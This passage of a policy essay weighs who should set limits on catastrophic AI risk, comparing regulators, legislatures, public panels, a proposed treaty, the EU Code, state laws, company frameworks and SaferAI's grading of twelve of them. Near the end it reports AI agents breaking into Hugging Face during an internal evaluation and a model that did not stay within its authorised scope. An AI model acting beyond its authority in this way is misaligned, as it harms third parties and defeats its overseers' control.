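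The best argument for letting companies set limits is that there may be no regulator to do it. Governments often act late. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only in 1978, after several failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. Until a government acts, a company's own limit is better than none, and legislators can later use it as a draft.

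But voluntary limits leave gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at or after the Seoul summit. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks but not published them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

### Regulators, legislatures and public panels

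A regulator can demand a risk assessment and has staff who can understand it, but its incentives aren't neutral either. The public blames officials for a disaster they allowed and seldom for a medicine or discovery their caution delayed, so a regulator left to itself may set the limit too strictly. If its government wants to win a technological race, the regulator may instead set the limit too loosely.

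A legislature has a better claim to decide how much risk to accept, because voters can remove its members, but it is badly placed to work out what a limit means for a particular model. The legislature could reasonably set the limit's severity and frequency, while a regulator divides the total among developers and checks their evidence, and developers supply the estimates. The Dutch nuclear rules resemble this division, since the government put the frequencies into a decree and operators must produce the analysis.

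Public panels could inform the legislature's choice. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many interested groups. While writing their own proposals, they held a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. Participants in such meetings find mistakes in a draft, but most of them are specialists. A panel drawn at random from the public would be a better guide to what people will tolerate, provided its members have time to question experts.

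The organisers would still influence the answer through how they word the questions. People respond differently to questions about deaths than to questions about lives saved, so a panel should see every choice in both forms. It should also see each limit stated both per year and over 50 years, because 1 in 10,000 a year sounds much smaller than 1 in 200 over a working lifetime.

### When one country's choice exposes everyone

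The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 report *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* includes the principle that other people's activities shouldn't significantly raise our everyday risk without our personal consent. A Danish regulator can apply this principle to a factory in Denmark but not to an AI model trained in California or Hangzhou, even though a pandemic started with that model's help could kill people in Denmark.

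National decision-makers also have a reason to accept too much risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths were spread evenly, it would bear about $360 million of the $9.1 billion yearly cost of the four-scenario release. If the country gained $1 billion a year from the release, the release would pass a cost-benefit test that counted only Americans, but it would fail one that counted everyone unless people elsewhere gained more than $8 billion a year.

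The loosest national limit then matters most. Suppose ten countries each host developers whose combined extinction risk equals the national limit. Nine set the limit at 1 in 100 million a year, and the tenth sets it at 1 in 100,000 a year. The total risk is just over 1 in 100,000 a year. The nine cautious countries account for less than 1% of it, so their strict laws give their own citizens almost no protection.

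A large market gives a government some influence abroad. The European Union can impose conditions on any company that sells a model there, wherever the company trained it. But those conditions don't apply to a developer who never sells in Europe, and keeping a model off the European market doesn't stop people elsewhere from using it to cause a pandemic.

Governments recognised the need for a common limit at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Later in 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that global efforts had not yet produced agreement on an appropriate level of risk.

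MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

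Their treaty sets its limits in computation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. These limits are much easier to verify than a probability, because inspectors can count chips. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Their treaty can work without specifying an acceptable chance while the halt lasts, but whoever decided to end the halt would need a figure.

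That decision would fall to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which together have just over a fifth of the world's people. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because those two countries lead AI development and a small group can change the rules quickly. These are good reasons to think the council could work, but the other four-fifths of people would have no say. A panel of 100 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. It would have more legitimacy but no means of enforcement, so the council might reasonably ask it for advice on the level of risk.

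### What the public rules specify

People can check whether a limit is met only if it states the harm, the people covered, the activity and period, the form of the limit, its level, any total across developers, and the evidence required. The table shows which of these the main public rules on catastrophic AI risk specify.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois laws | White House accord |
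|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Systemic risk", with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | No figure reported |
| People covered | No list; the risk must significantly affect the EU market | Anyone | None reported |
| Activity and period | A model's whole life; no period for the risk | Development, storage, use and deployment; no period for the risk | Company controls; no period reported |
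| Form | Risk tiers that each company defines | Severity line | Internal controls |
| Level | Left to each company | None | None reported |
| Total across developers | None | None | None reported |
| How a company shows compliance | Framework and model reports sent to the EU's AI Office | Published framework and reports | External auditor and board committee |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a rule for accepting risk. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory has to decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It does this mainly by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may also use risk estimates, but the Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable level for them.

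The company behind the four-scenario release could therefore define a risk tier as the ability to supply a complete pathogen design, find that its model can't do so reliably, and judge the risk acceptable. It might never consider the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic. The AI Office could challenge the company's reasoning, but the Code contains no numerical limit to hold the company to.

The Code also lets companies choose the format of any estimate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may report a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of probabilities with a range of losses in euros. Only a numerical format would let an official compare two companies or add their risks together.

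Its most useful requirement for a numerical limit is a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such margins.

The three state laws rely on disclosure. Their severity threshold determines which risks a company must address, but the company decides how much of each risk to accept. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

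California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This penalty gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is probably impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep the yearly risk of a million deaths below 1 in 10,000. The law would avoid this problem if it set the number itself. The maximum fine is also so low that a developer that had promised the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example would save money by leaving it out and paying for several violations.

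President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can still be valuable, because outsiders otherwise have to trust a company's account of itself. But without an agreed level of acceptable risk, the auditor can confirm only that the company followed its procedures.

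### What the company frameworks specify

The public rules let companies set the acceptable level of risk, so anyone checking for that level has to look in the companies' own frameworks. The next table covers the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Catastrophic" harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | "Severe harm" |
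| People covered | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Activity and period | Training and release; no period for the risk | Development and release; no period for the risk | Release and some internal use; no period for the risk |
| Form | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| Level | "Acceptable", with no probability | No probability | "Heightened risk", with no probability |
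| Total across developers | None | None | None |
| Who judges compliance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse decisions | "Appropriate governance function" |

Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

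The companies also define risk partly by what competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would meet that condition.

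A company can also rewrite its framework. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also added a provision for comparing risk with that of competitors when deciding on a release. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but it had dropped the commitment by August.

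In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with one that dropped the promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining this change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for their own changes. The explanation helps outsiders judge the decision, but the people exposed to the risk had no part in making it. OpenAI's framework may change soon too, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

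### How graders scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, published their assessment in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked the results for consistency. The graders considered only the text of each framework and gave less credit for "may" than for "will".

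The median overall score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The graders based 80% of the risk tolerance score on how well a company defines the risk it will accept, and 20% on how it arrived at that definition. The definition score is the average of three criteria: whether the company describes its tolerance in words, attaches a probability to a described scenario, and gives numbers for both severity and probability. Meta scored 75%, 10% and 0% on these, an average of about 28%. It scored 0% on how it arrived at its definition, so its total was about 22%.

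| Company | Tolerance in words | Scenario with a probability | Total for risk tolerance | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 7% | 34% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
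| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 3% | 8% |

All twelve scored 0% for giving numbers for both severity and probability. Even the 10% scores for giving a scenario with a probability are generous. Meta received 10% for hoping that research would improve the measurement of risks and benefits, and OpenAI received 10% for quantifying severe harm without saying how likely it could be.

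Anthropic scores only 7% for risk tolerance but has the highest overall score, because it does much better on governance and safeguards. A high overall rank therefore doesn't mean that a company has said clearly how much risk it accepts.

The scores for how companies set their risk tolerance are relevant to legitimacy. Eleven companies got 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on research and industry forums, which is not the same as consulting the people at risk.

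The grading criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors also worked on the grading, so a company with a different approach to risk could score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. The graders disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. The zeros for numerical tolerance depend little on judgement, because a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

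A high score wouldn't show that a company's tolerance was reasonable, either. The graders check whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company that accepted a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a million deaths could score well for stating that tolerance. The criterion for a fully numerical tolerance requires severity multiplied by probability, which has the same weakness as expected deaths. To set a limit on societal risk, a company would have to state severity and probability separately.

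### Two decisions made without a probability limit

In 2026, Anthropic rated a risk from its models "very low" in one system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) and "low" in a later one. Reporting the increase was more candid than repeating the old phrase. But Anthropic had not published a probability limit, so readers couldn't tell whether the higher risk was still acceptable.

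Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills at least a million people, and "low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under a limit of 1 in 50,000, a model with "very low" risk would pass and one with "low" risk would fail. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, both would pass. If the 1 in 1,000 limit covered the whole industry, the combined risk from ten developers, each with a "low" risk, could reach it.

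A societal limit would have required Anthropic to give a range of probabilities for each death toll the limit covered, explain what had raised those probabilities, and show that the upper end of each range stayed within Anthropic's share of the limit. It might have been able to do this. An outsider could then have disputed a particular estimate instead of guessing what "low" meant.

OpenAI made the kind of cautious decision that a safety process is meant to produce. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

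A societal limit would have required OpenAI to estimate the chance of mass deaths from that result. If a model exceeds its authority in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and would perform 100 million tasks a year after release, there would be 100,000 incidents a year. Keeping the chance of a million deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year would then require that, on average, each incident have less than a 1 in a billion chance of leading to such a disaster. Nobody could show that from test results alone, so under these assumptions a limit would have supported the decision not to release.

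The same calculation applies to a model that stays inside the company. If employees used it for a million tasks a year, it would exceed its authority 1,000 times, and each incident would need to have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the disaster. Shelving the release would cut incidents by 99%, but the company would still have to show that the remaining use was safe enough. The company's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any public release of the models was at issue.

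A published limit would also constrain OpenAI's next release decision. If OpenAI trains a version that exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000, incidents after release fall to 10,000 a year, and the tolerable chance of catastrophe per incident rises to 1 in 100 million. Regulators could ask for evidence that the model meets that figure. Currently, OpenAI can decide that the improvement is sufficient, and nobody outside the company has a number to check that decision against.
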